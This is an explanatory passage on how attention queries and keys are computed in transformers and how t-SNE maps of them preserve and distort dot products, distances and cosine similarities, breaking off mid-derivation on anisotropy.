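# Using t-SNE to visualise transformer queries and keys, and what the method preserves and distorts

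## Queries, keys and why they are drawn as maps

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. It splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, for images, square patches of pixels) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Information passes between tokens through a mechanism called attention, for which the network computes two more vectors per token, a query and a key. How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much information the first token receives from the second.

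Queries and keys are vectors with dozens of coordinates, too many to plot directly. Researchers often visualise them with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places the vectors in a plane so that near neighbours tend to stay near. The result is a scatter plot, or map, with one dot for each query or key. These maps are easy to make, but people can easily read too much into them, mostly because t-SNE compares queries with keys differently from the way the model does.

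### From token vectors to attention weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their standard model gave each token a vector of 512 numbers and each attention layer eight attention heads, small units that work in parallel. Every head has its own two learned matrices, W_Q and W_K. For a token with vector x, the head computes

q = W_Q x (the query) and k = W_K x (the key),

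and in that model each had 64 numbers. Going from 512 numbers to 64 throws a good deal away. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), whose *AttentionViz* is the best-known tool for mapping queries and keys, describe the matrices as selecting one type of information from the token's vector. Different heads can therefore pick up different relations. In their example sentence, "The brown capybara is sleeping now", an adjective–noun relation links "brown" to "capybara" and a subject–verb relation links "capybara" to "is".

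The head then scores each key against the query. The score is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the square root of d, the number of coordinates. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one:

weight of key j for query i = softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d).

These shares are the attention weights. The head uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values, which carry the content that moves from token to token. Values do not affect the weights, and maps of queries and keys omit them. In models that generate text left to right, the average includes only the current token and those before it.

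Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d. If the coordinates of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each product of two coordinates also has mean 0 and variance 1, and since the products are uncorrelated, their variances add. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the full proof that the dot product has variance d and that dividing by √d brings it back to 1. For a head with 64 coordinates, unscaled scores would typically be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores that large push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish, which slows training. The divisor matters little when reading a map, because it is the same for every pair in a head and so doesn't change the order of the scores.

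A small example shows the whole calculation. Take a toy head with d = 4, so that √d = 2, one query and three keys:

- q = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- k₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- k₂ = (3, 3, 1, 1)
- k₃ = (1, −1, 1, −1)

The dot products with q are 4, 8 and 0. Halving them gives scores of 2, 4 and 0. The exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 54.60 and 1, which sum to 62.99, so the attention weights are 11.7% for k₁, 86.7% for k₂ and 1.6% for k₃.

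Removing k₂ from the input raises the weight on k₁ from 11.7% to 88.1%, even though q and k₁ are unchanged and their dot product is still 4. An attention weight depends on the query and all the keys it is compared with, so the positions of one query and one key on a map can at best reflect their dot product.

Standard attention is also generally asymmetric, because queries and keys come from different matrices and the softmax normalises separately for each query (Huang and Raza, 2026, *Gaussian Mixture Attention*). "Capybara" may attend strongly to "is" while "is" barely attends to "capybara", so a token needs two dots on a map, one for its query and one for its key.

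### The other query and key, at the output layer

*Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models* (Peng, An and Shang, 2024) uses "query" and "key" for different vectors. The query is the final vector a language model produces after processing a text, which encodes the context so far. The keys are stored vectors, one for every entry in the model's vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the query with each key and applies a softmax to the results.

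Scoring vocabulary keys uses nearly the same arithmetic as an attention head, without the division by √d, but the vectors differ in ways that matter for a map. A head's keys depend on the input, so the word "bank" gets a different key in each sentence, while vocabulary keys are fixed after training. Vocabulary keys also have as many dimensions as the model's final vector, whereas a head's keys have fewer, and there is one set for the whole model instead of one per head. The softmax over vocabulary keys produces a probability for each possible next token, so a high score means that a token is a likely prediction, not that one token attends to another.

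Peng and colleagues used t-SNE on this second pair. For a prompt such as a request to name scientists, they plotted the query together with the keys of the 100 next tokens that the model ranked highest. A plot captioned "queries and keys" may show either pair, and readers often can't tell which from the caption alone.

### What a map adds

The usual pictures of attention show the weights directly. A heatmap is a grid with a row for each query and a column for each key, shaded by attention weight. A line diagram lists the tokens twice, in two columns, and joins them with lines. Vig and Belinkov (2019) used line diagrams in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, with heavier lines for larger weights. One diagram showed a GPT-2 head in which tokens attended mainly to the token just before them.

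Both pictures are exact, and they work very well for a single sentence. They are impractical for learning what a head does in general, because a pattern in one sentence may be an accident of that sentence, and the only way to find out is to check more sentences. The models that Yeh and colleagues studied have 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total, so checking every head on 200 sentences would take 28,800 heatmaps.

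A map puts those 200 sentences on one plot per head. Yeh and colleagues plotted about 10,000 points for each head of a language model, queries and keys combined. Each point originally has 64 coordinates, as in the 2017 transformer, and the projection reduces these to two or three.

*SANVis* (2019), an earlier visual analysis tool, looked beyond single inputs. It collected the query and key vectors of all the words in a validation set and clustered the queries and keys separately. It then compared the centre of each query cluster with the centre of each key cluster by their dot product, and summarised the parts of speech and positions in every cluster. This keeps the comparison that the model itself uses, which a t-SNE map does not, but the analyst sees summaries of clusters, not how individual tokens lie within and between them.

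Seeing individual tokens mainly helps researchers notice things they hadn't thought to look for. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of projection methods, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) argue that two-dimensional plots help to generate hypotheses, which then need separate tests. They concede that a visual impression can mislead and is hard to shake off. One researcher interviewed by Yeh and colleagues wanted attention maps for this purpose, to get an intuitive sense of a model and form hypotheses to test. Another asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" after looking at the finished plots.

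### Why t-SNE and not PCA

The older choice is principal component analysis (PCA), a linear projection onto the directions along which the data vary most. De Bodt and colleagues note that no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more of the variance. However, *DREAMS* (2025) explains that PCA can project points that lie far apart onto nearly the same spot, so that small local groups merge.

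t-SNE makes the opposite trade. It tries to keep close points close and, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) puts it, models distant points "with much weaker constraints". Lambert, Couplet and colleagues (2025) show the difference in *FUnc-SNE* with data on gene activity in rat brain cells. PCA set the neurons far from the other cells and separated excitatory neurons from inhibitory ones. t-SNE gave up that largest-scale arrangement and brought out a finer hierarchy of clusters, which PCA had hidden.

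People studying attention usually want the fine detail. The softmax exaggerates differences between scores: in the toy example, a dot product twice as large received more than seven times the weight. A query's attention can therefore be concentrated on a few keys, and a plot that keeps only the directions of greatest variance may show little about which keys those are. PCA is still useful, and AttentionViz offers it alongside t-SNE and UMAP, a related neighbour-based method.

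Another reason Peng and colleagues gave for choosing t-SNE was its "ability to maintain the cosine similarity relationship in the high dimension space". This is a stronger claim than saying that t-SNE keeps neighbours together. t-SNE usually takes Euclidean distances as input, so whether it preserves cosine similarities depends on how the two measures are related.

### Dot products and distances

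Four measures come up whenever people discuss these maps. For a query q and a key k with an angle θ between them:

- The dot product is q·k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q_d k_d, which also equals |q||k| cos θ.
- The norm |q| is the length of the vector, the square root of q·q.
- Cosine similarity is q·k / (|q||k|). It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and it ignores length.
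- Euclidean distance |q − k| is the straight-line distance between the tips of the two vectors, the square root of the summed squared differences of their coordinates.

Multiplying out (q − k)·(q − k) gives the identity that ties them together:

|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2q·k.

With the norms held fixed, a larger dot product between a query and a key means a smaller distance between them. If the norms vary, a pair with a larger dot product can be farther apart, as happens in the toy head.

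| Key | Dot product with q | Attention weight | Norm | Cosine similarity with q | Distance from q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 4 | 11.7% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| k₂ | 8 | 86.7% | 4.47 | 0.89 | 2.83 |
| k₃ | 0 | 1.6% | 2 | 0 | 2.83 |

k₁ is the closest key to the query because the two vectors are identical, but k₂ has the largest dot product with the query and gets most of the attention. k₃ is exactly as far from the query as k₂, yet it gets almost no attention. Cosine similarity distinguishes k₂ from k₃, but like distance, it ranks k₁ first.

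Huang and Raza draw a general distinction between similarity and distance. A distance is never negative and is zero only between a point and itself, so nothing can be closer to a point than the point itself. The dot product has no upper limit. Lengthening a key that points roughly in the query's direction keeps raising its score, even though the key eventually moves farther from the query.

How much this matters depends on the keys' norms more than on the queries'. Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention Scoring Functions*, part of an online textbook, rearranges the identity into the form

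−½|q − k|² = q·k − ½|k|² − ½|q|².

If a head used the left-hand side as its score, the last term on the right would cancel in the softmax, because it is the same for every key for a given query. The term in |k|² would cancel only if all keys had the same norm. In that case, ranking keys by closeness and ranking them by dot product give the same order for every query. *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) works through the case where all queries and keys have length 1, in which the softmax of the negative half squared distances gives exactly the same weights as the softmax of the dot products.

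According to the textbook, the key term can often be dropped without much harm, because normalisation layers tend to give vectors well-bounded and often constant norms. That holds when the keys come straight out of such a layer. In the transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, though, the normalised vector is multiplied by the matrix W_K to give the key, and a matrix generally stretches some directions more than others. Yeh and colleagues report that query and key norms do vary in practice, so the link between dot product and distance is "not precise". To tighten that link, they adjust the vectors before projecting them.

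When keys have different norms, ranking them by closeness to a query is the same as ranking them by q·k − ½|k|², the dot product minus a penalty for length. t-SNE takes these distances as input, so a long key that receives most of a query's attention can be far from that query even before the reduction from 64 dimensions to two introduces any distortion.

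## How t-SNE turns vectors into a map

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. The method improves on SNE (stochastic neighbour embedding), which Hinton and Sam Roweis had published in 2002. Both methods match probabilities instead of distances. t-SNE computes an affinity for every pair of original vectors, which is roughly the probability that the two are neighbours. It uses a different formula to compute affinities for the dots on the map, then moves the dots until their affinities match those of the vectors as closely as it can get them. The vectors affect the map only through their affinities and the dots' starting positions.

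### From distances to affinities

Take n points x₁, …, xₙ, for instance the queries and keys of one head. The conditional affinity of point j, seen from point i, is

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all points except i. The numerator is the height at xⱼ of a bell curve (a Gaussian) with its centre at xᵢ and width σᵢ. If someone picked a neighbour for point i at random, in proportion to those heights, p(j|i) would be the chance of picking j.

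This is a softmax, the same function that produces attention weights, but its scores are negative squared distances instead of dot products. (Like any softmax, it stays the same if all the scores shift by one constant.) The toy head with one query and three keys shows how much the change of score matters:

| Key | Squared distance from q | Affinity if σ = 1 | Affinity if σ = 2 | Attention weight |
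|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0 | 96.5% | 57.6% | 11.7% |
| k₂ | 8 | 1.8% | 21.2% | 86.7% |
| k₃ | 8 | 1.8% | 21.2% | 1.6% |

A larger σ spreads the affinity more evenly across the keys but never changes their order. k₂ and k₃ are equally far from q, so their affinities are equal at every σ.

### Perplexity

The user doesn't set σ directly. Points in a crowded region need a narrow bell curve and points in a sparse region a wide one, so t-SNE finds a separate σ for every point. What the user chooses is the perplexity, which for point i is

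Perp = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

H is the entropy of the conditional affinities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If k points each have affinity 1/k and the rest have none, the perplexity is k, which is why van der Maaten and Hinton describe it as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours. In the toy head, q has a perplexity of 1.2 when σ = 1 and 2.7 when σ = 2. It cannot exceed 3 because there are only three other points. Perplexity rises with σ, so a binary search quickly finds the σ that gives the perplexity the user chose.

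t-SNE gives every point the same perplexity, or effective number of neighbours. This tends to even out the sizes of clusters on the map. It also hides differences in attention, since one query may put nearly all its attention on a single key while another spreads it over hundreds. The map is therefore a poor guide to how concentrated a head's attention is.

Van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as the usual range for perplexity and used 40 in all their experiments. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) suggest in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that perplexity should be roughly the size of the clusters one expects to see. These rules can give very different values. Yeh and colleagues' maps have about 10,000 points per head, so a perplexity of 30 gives each point a neighbourhood of about 0.3% of the data, while a cluster might hold a thousand points. Small neighbourhoods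 can still hold a large cluster together because they overlap, but the cluster is more likely to break up than with larger neighbourhoods.

Perplexity also has an upper limit. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) shows that at a perplexity of n − 1, every point has the same affinity to every other, whatever the data, and the best possible map puts all the dots on one spot.

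### One affinity per pair

Conditional affinities depend on the direction. In the toy head, with σ = 2 around every point, k₂ has an affinity of 21% seen from q, but q has an affinity of 47% seen from k₂. The query has a closer neighbour in k₁, whereas k₂ has nothing closer than q and k₁. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by n:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

Summed over all ordered pairs, these affinities come to 1. They form the table P that the map has to match.

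Van der Maaten and Hinton rejected a simpler method, which uses one σ for all points and normalises over all pairs at once, because it handles outliers badly. A point far from all the others would have tiny affinities to them, so its dot could go almost anywhere with little effect on the loss. With the averaged formula, each point's affinities sum to more than 1/(2n), so even an outlier's position has a significant effect on the loss.

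### The cost of a bad layout

On the map, each point i has a position yᵢ in the plane. Writing d for the distance between two dots, t-SNE defines their map affinity as

qᵢⱼ = (1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + dₖₗ²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs. The function 1/(1 + d²) is the curve of Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the "t" in the method's name. It has no σ to adjust, so one scale applies to the whole map.

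The mismatch between the two tables is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

C is zero when the tables agree and positive otherwise. Even for some simple data, no layout makes the tables match closely. Li and Mossel prove this for a set of mutually perpendicular vectors, half of them twice as long as the rest, with the same σ for all. Once the set is large enough, C stays above a fixed positive constant for every possible layout.

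Since C can't reach zero, it matters which errors it tolerates. Both tables sum to 1, so adding q − p to every term leaves the total unchanged and gives each pair a cost of its own that is never negative:

cost of a pair = p log(p/q) − p + q.

In this example, affinities are in millionths and logarithms are natural. If two true neighbours have an affinity of p = 100 in the original data, but the map places them so far apart that their affinity there is q = 1, the penalty is 362. If two non-neighbours have p = 1 but the map places them close together, with q = 100, the penalty is only 94. The difference widens as the errors get worse. Separating the neighbours until q = 0.01 raises their penalty to 821, while placing non-neighbours with p = 0.01 equally close together gives a penalty of just under 100. The penalty for separating neighbours has no upper limit, but the penalty for joining non-neighbours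 can never exceed q, the share of the map's total affinity given to the wrong pair. This is why van der Maaten and Hinton say the objective concentrates on local structure.

### The crowding problem

Like t-SNE, SNE prioritised keeping neighbours together, but it used a Gaussian for the map as well as for the original vectors, and points tended to bunch up in the middle of its maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton attributed this to a lack of room on the map, which they called the crowding problem.

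Volume grows much faster with radius in many dimensions than area does in two. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4. If points fill the ten-dimensional ball evenly, about one in a thousand lies within half the radius of the centre. In a disc, that inner region takes up a quarter of the area, which leaves three quarters for all the other points. Equal distances are also hard to preserve in a plane, where at most three points can all be equally far from each other, compared with eleven in ten dimensions.

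A map that gets the small distances right has to put moderately distant points much too far away. In SNE, each of those points exerts a slight pull towards the centre, and there are so many of them that together they crush the map inwards and close the gaps between clusters.

t-SNE's answer is to let moderate distances become large ones. The curve 1/(1 + d²) has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly, so a small affinity corresponds to a very large distance. Suppose a pair of close neighbours sits at distance 0.1 on the map. The table gives the distance at which a pair with a smaller affinity would ideally sit:

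| Affinity compared with the near pair | t-SNE, 1/(1 + d²) | SNE, exp(−d²) |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| One tenth | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| One hundredth | 10 | 2.1 |
| One thousandth | 32 | 2.6 |

A Gaussian of the form exp(−d²/2) falls to a hundredth of its peak at a distance of about 3, and all the points with similarities between a tenth and a thousandth of the peak have to fit in a thin ring. The t-distribution gives them much more room to spread out.

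The extra room distorts scale. Suppose a point has one neighbour at a distance of σ in the original space. By the Gaussian formula, a second point with a hundredth of that neighbour's affinity is 3.2σ away. In the map, this ratio of 3.2 would ideally become a ratio of 100. No layout achieves this for all pairs at once, but the stretching is part of the design and would happen even with perfect optimisation.

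### Attraction, repulsion and early exaggeration

t-SNE finds the layout by gradient descent: it repeatedly moves every dot a small step in the direction that lowers C fastest. For dot i that direction is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / (1 + dᵢⱼ²).

The bracket (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) splits the sum into two forces. Apart from a factor of 4, the dots in each pair attract each other with strength p·d/(1 + d²) and repel each other with strength q·d/(1 + d²), so they move closer if p is larger than q and apart if it is smaller. Attraction acts almost entirely between neighbours, because p is close to zero for other pairs, while repulsion acts between all pairs.

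The factor d/(1 + d²) keeps both forces bounded. It peaks at ½ when d = 1 and is about 0.1 at both d = 0.1 and d = 10. In SNE, the force grew with distance and attraction dominated. On van der Maaten and Hinton's plot of the forces, the strongest attraction was about 19 and the strongest repulsion about 1. t-SNE pushes dissimilar vectors apart much more strongly than SNE does when they land close together on the map, which partly makes up for the small penalty that the objective gives that error.

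The plain algorithm computes every pair of points at each step. A map of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs, and van der Maaten and Hinton considered larger datasets infeasible. In *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, van der Maaten (2014) approximated the forces between points with a variant of the Barnes–Hut algorithm, which reduced the work for n points from the order of n² to the order of n log n.

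Clusters that start in the wrong places soon block each other's way, so van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the pᵢⱼ by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, a trick they named early exaggeration. This strengthens attraction without changing repulsion. Neighbours contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, and the clumps can move freely. Van der Maaten later chose a factor of 12 for the first 250 steps (quoted in Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017, *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*), which is now standard.

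*Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data* (Cai and Ma, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how the dots move. During early exaggeration all the dots are close together, so 1/(1 + d²) is nearly 1 and every map affinity is nearly the same. Each step then in effect moves every dot slightly towards an average of its neighbours, weighted by their affinities in the data. If the data consist of groups with no affinity between them, repeated averaging gathers each group around its own point. Cai and Ma prove that, for large n, this matches a form of spectral clustering, an older technique that finds groups in a network from the eigenvectors of a matrix of its connections. Where each group ends up on the map depends on the random start, not on the group's position in the data.

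Once the exaggeration stops, the clumps push each other apart and the map expands rapidly. Cai and Ma call this the amplification phase. The expansion then slows to almost nothing, and the dots mostly rearrange themselves locally. Most of the sorting into clusters may happen before the exaggeration stops. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 5, with a much stronger exaggeration than usual, and found that essentially all the clustering happened in the early stage.

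Gradient descent can also get stuck, because C has many local minima, which are layouts that no small move improves. Linderman and Steinerberger applied the standard software to points along a simple line in three dimensions. The random start left the line tangled, and the later steps couldn't untangle it. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged the problem in 2008 but found that the quality of their maps varied little from run to run.

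### What is guaranteed

For about its first decade, the case for t-SNE rested mostly on its results. Van der Maaten and Hinton used it to map 6,000 handwritten digits, and it separated the ten classes almost perfectly without using their labels. Three rival methods left large overlaps between the classes. With a version of t-SNE that drew on all 60,000 images, classifying digits by their nearest neighbour on the two-dimensional map gave an error rate of 5.13%, compared with 5.75% using the original 784 pixel values.

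t-SNE grouped photographs of faces less tidily. There were ten pictures of each person, and for some people these split into two clusters, usually because the person faced another way or wore glasses in some of them. t-SNE worked correctly here, since those pictures differed a lot in their pixels. It groups points only by the distances it receives, which may not match the categories a researcher has in mind.

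Proofs came later, and they cover data that already consist of clear clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that during early exaggeration the dots of a cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball. Their result has three conditions:

- Any two points in the same cluster must have at least a minimum affinity.
- The exaggeration factor and the step size must be in balance, so that the dots contract without overshooting.
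- All the dots must start inside a small square.

The less affinity a cluster has with the rest of the data, the smaller the ball. The standard settings meet the second condition up to roughly 20,000 points. The theorem doesn't rule out two clusters contracting to the same place. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start, but did not prove it.

Arora and colleagues closed that gap for round, well-separated clusters. They count a cluster as visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far from each other as from any dot outside it. Under the following conditions, all clusters come out visible with a probability of at least 99%:

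- Clusters are round, in the sense that distances within a cluster are all of similar size. No two points are much closer than the typical distance, and more than half of the cluster is within that distance of any given point.
- Clusters are separate. Squared distances between clusters exceed those within them by a margin that grows with the logarithm of n.
- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points, and the number of clusters is small compared with the fifth root of n.
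- The exaggeration factor is very large, though still well below n.

The clusters don't need empty space around them. For Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the centres only have to be d^¼ apart, while each cluster has a radius of about √d. In the 64 dimensions of a typical head, this means the centres of clusters with a radius of 8 only have to be about 3 apart. A linear projection would merge such clusters.

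The other conditions are harder to meet. The fifth root of 10,000 is only 6.3. For two clusters among 10,000 points, the exaggeration factor would have to be well above 3,700, but the usual value is 12. Queries and keys may not form round clusters either. If a word occurs several times, some of its keys could nearly coincide, and near-duplicates increase the gap that the theorem requires between clusters.

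Cai and Ma allow a wider range of settings and clusters that are not fully separate. The affinities only have to be close to those of a dataset with no links between its groups. Early exaggeration has to end sooner when the clustering is weaker, because too many steps can produce false clusters. For weakly clustered data, they suggest a limit of (log n)² steps, or about 84 for 10,000 points, a third of the usual 250. Even then, they consider only cluster membership reliable, not the relative positions of the clusters.

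Li and Mossel also point out that the guarantee of Arora and colleagues applies to the layout at the end of early exaggeration, but people publish the map produced hundreds of steps later. In Li and Mossel's experiments, the two layouts differed significantly. The proofs explain why t-SNE is good at finding clusters, but they don't guarantee that any particular map made with ordinary settings is accurate.

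These guarantees also apply in only one direction, from clusters in the data to clusters on the map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes them as guarantees of true positives, which leave open how often a map shows clusters that the data lack or misses clusters that the data have. For the second kind of error, the paper cites a 2021 empirical study by Yang and colleagues, which found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not satisfy the separation conditions of Arora and colleagues.

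### Settings that a paper should report

t-SNE can produce quite different maps from the same vectors depending on its settings, so a published map needs its settings listed beside it. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a good example in *Spatial Induction Heads*, a study of small transformers that predict patterns on a grid. They used t-SNE on the token vectors that pass between layers, not on queries and keys, but a map of queries and keys would need the same settings listed. They reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions with PCA, then ran t-SNE with Euclidean distance, a perplexity of 30, an exaggeration of 12 and 1,000 steps. They took the starting positions from PCA, let the software choose the learning rate (the size of the steps), used the Barnes–Hut approximation for the forces, and set the random seed to 42.

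*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which maps embeddings with 1,536 coordinates, has a similar list with one important difference:

| Setting | Van der Maaten and Hinton | Kazemian and colleagues | *Perturbation Dose Responses* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions after PCA | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Distance | Euclidean | Euclidean | Cosine |
| Perplexity | 40 | 30 | 30, lower for small samples |
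| Starting positions | Random | From PCA | From PCA |
| Learning rate | 100 at first, then adaptive | Automatic | Automatic |

The initial PCA step saves time and removes some noise. For a head with 64 coordinates, reducing to 50 drops only the 14 directions along which the vectors vary least. This usually loses little, though a direction with little variance can still matter to the dot product.

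Perplexity should be chosen relative to the number of points. *Perturbation Dose Responses* caps it at a quarter of N − 1, where N is the sample size, so samples of 120 points or fewer get a value below 30. Without a cap, t-SNE on a small sample can come close to treating every point as a neighbour of every other, which would make the map useless.

Reporting the seed lets other people reproduce the picture, given the same data and software. It doesn't show that another seed would have given a similar picture, so a paper should also report how many runs the researchers looked at. For queries and keys, readers also need to know the layer and head, the number of vectors of each kind, the text they came from, and any shifting or rescaling done before the projection.

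The choice of distance is easy to overlook because it is often left at its default. In the toy head, switching from Euclidean distance to cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) breaks the tie between k₂ and k₃.

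## What t-SNE does with cosine similarity

t-SNE only partly maintains cosine similarities, although Peng and colleagues chose it on the grounds that it maintains them. If all the vectors have length 1, t-SNE works from their cosines, but the map depends only on the order of each point's highest cosines and the relative gaps between them, not on the values themselves. Two dots can be side by side whether the cosine between their vectors is 0.9 or 0.09.

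### From cosines to affinities

For two vectors a and b of length 1, the identity linking distances and dot products reduces to

|a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

For vectors scaled to unit length, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so a nearest-neighbour search gives the same list with either measure (Bouhsine, 2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*).

Putting 2 − 2 cos θ into t-SNE's formula for affinities produces a factor of exp(−1/σᵢ²) in every term, above and below the line. It cancels, which leaves

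p(j|i) = exp(cosᵢⱼ/σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(cosᵢₖ/σᵢ²).

This is a softmax over cosines. Its temperature is σᵢ², the number that divides the scores. The lower the temperature, the more the shares concentrate on the highest scores.

Attention has a similar form. A head's score equals cos θ multiplied by |q||k|/√d. If all the keys have the same norm, the attention weights are a softmax over cosines with a temperature of √d/(|q||k|). In a head with 64 coordinates, queries and keys of length 8 give a temperature of 8/64 = 0.125. (A vector whose 64 coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 has a length of about 8.)

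The two softmaxes still differ in how their temperature is set. In attention it depends on the norms of the queries and keys, so the model learns it, whereas in t-SNE it depends on the perplexity the user chose. The softmax in attention also sums only over keys from the same text, but the one in t-SNE sums over all the other points on the map, including keys from other texts and, if the map shows both kinds, other queries.

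### Why the values drop out

Suppose a point has three neighbours with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and that σ² = 0.1. The exponents are 9, 8 and 1, and the affinities are 73.1%, 26.9% and 0.02%. Lowering every cosine by 0.7 lowers every exponent by 7, which doesn't change the affinities. Dividing every cosine by 10 doesn't change them either, because t-SNE adjusts σ to keep the perplexity fixed, at about 1.8 in this example, and so reduces σ² to 0.01. If σ stayed the same, the affinities would become more even.

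| Cosines of the three neighbours | Fitted σ² | t-SNE affinities | Attention weights at temperature 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1 | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0.02% | 68.9%, 31.0%, 0.1% |
| 0.2, 0.1, −0.6 | 0.1 | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0.02% | 68.9%, 31.0%, 0.1% |
| 0.09, 0.08, 0.01 | 0.01 | 73.1%, 26.9%, 0.02% | 40.8%, 37.7%, 21.5% |

As the last column shows, only part of this loss matters for attention. Lowering all the cosines equally doesn't change attention either, because adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes for attention heads. Shrinking the gaps between them does change attention. A query with most of its attention on one key and a query with its attention spread almost evenly over three can have identical affinities.

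If one point in a map has closest neighbours with cosines of 0.95 and 0.94 and another has closest neighbours with cosines of 0.35 and 0.34, with the rest spaced in the same way, t-SNE assigns both points the same affinities. A reader therefore can't tell from a tight group of dots how high the cosines are.

Behind the example is a more general property, additive invariance: t-SNE gives the same map when one constant is added to all squared distances. Bergam and colleagues prove it and credit Lee and Verleysen, who investigated it independently in papers of 2011 and 2014. The proof takes one line. Write D for a squared distance and C for the constant. Then

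exp(−(D + C)/2σ²) = exp(−D/2σ²) · exp(−C/2σ²).

The last factor is the same for all of a point's neighbours, so it cancels when t-SNE divides by their sum. The affinities are unchanged at every σ, and so is the σ that produces the chosen perplexity. Bergam and colleagues also prove that multiplying all distances by a positive number s has no effect, because the fitted σ is multiplied by the same factor. Together, these results mean that t-SNE computes the same affinities from squared distances D and aD + C for any positive a. For unit vectors, D is 2 − 2 cos θ, so replacing every cos θ with α + β cos θ, for any positive β, also leaves the affinities unchanged.

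We can add a constant C to every squared distance by giving each vector its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that vector and 0 for all the others. Any two vectors then differ by √(C/2) in two more coordinates, so their squared distance grows by C. If the vectors originally had length 1, this divides the cosine between any two of them by 1 + C/2. With C = 18, cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.09, 0.08 and 0.01, as in the last row of the table.

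Random noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, because independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances between points became almost equal, but the t-SNE map hardly changed. They suggest that additive invariance may be useful for filtering out noise, though they also use it to show that a map can greatly overstate how separate clusters are. But in a 64-dimensional attention head, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.125 in size, so noise raises the squared distances only roughly equally.

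The invariance is exact for t-SNE itself, but Bergam and colleagues found that reducing the data with PCA first breaks it, because PCA discards some of the added coordinates. Even after PCA, they found datasets with similar maps but very different degrees of clustering.

### Only the nearest cosines count

The formula for p(j|i) includes every point, but most software uses only the closest ones. According to Debian's *tsne_algorithm.rst*, a documentation file for t-SNE software, more distant points have almost no affinity to point i, so the software keeps about three times as many neighbours as the perplexity and sets the other affinities to zero.

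On a map of 10,000 queries and keys with a perplexity of 30, t-SNE keeps about 90 neighbours for each point, or 0.9% of the others. The remaining cosines could be 0.3 or −0.3 without changing the affinities, as long as they stay below the cutoff. Peng and colleagues plotted one query and 100 keys, and with about 90 neighbours per point, nearly all the cosines would affect the affinities. At the usual settings, "maintaining the cosine similarity relationship" therefore applies to a much larger share of the pairs on a small map than on a large one.

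The list of neighbours may also be slightly wrong. openTSNE, a Python library for t-SNE, uses an exact neighbour search for datasets with fewer than 1,000 points and by default switches to a faster approximate search for larger ones. The approximate search can miss some near neighbours, and t-SNE then computes affinities without them.

### A direction that every vector shares

Vectors inside language models often lean towards a common direction. This property, called anisotropy, makes the cosines between them all high, and so harder to interpret directly. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether cosine is reliable for a particular text encoder. The effect of anisotropy on t-SNE depends on whether all the vectors lean by the same amount.

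Take a common direction e of length 1, and write each unit vector as

xᵢ = m e + √(1 − m²) zᵢ,

where zᵢ has length 1 and is perpendicular to e. The number m² is the share of each vector's squared length that lies along e. Multiplying out the dot product gives

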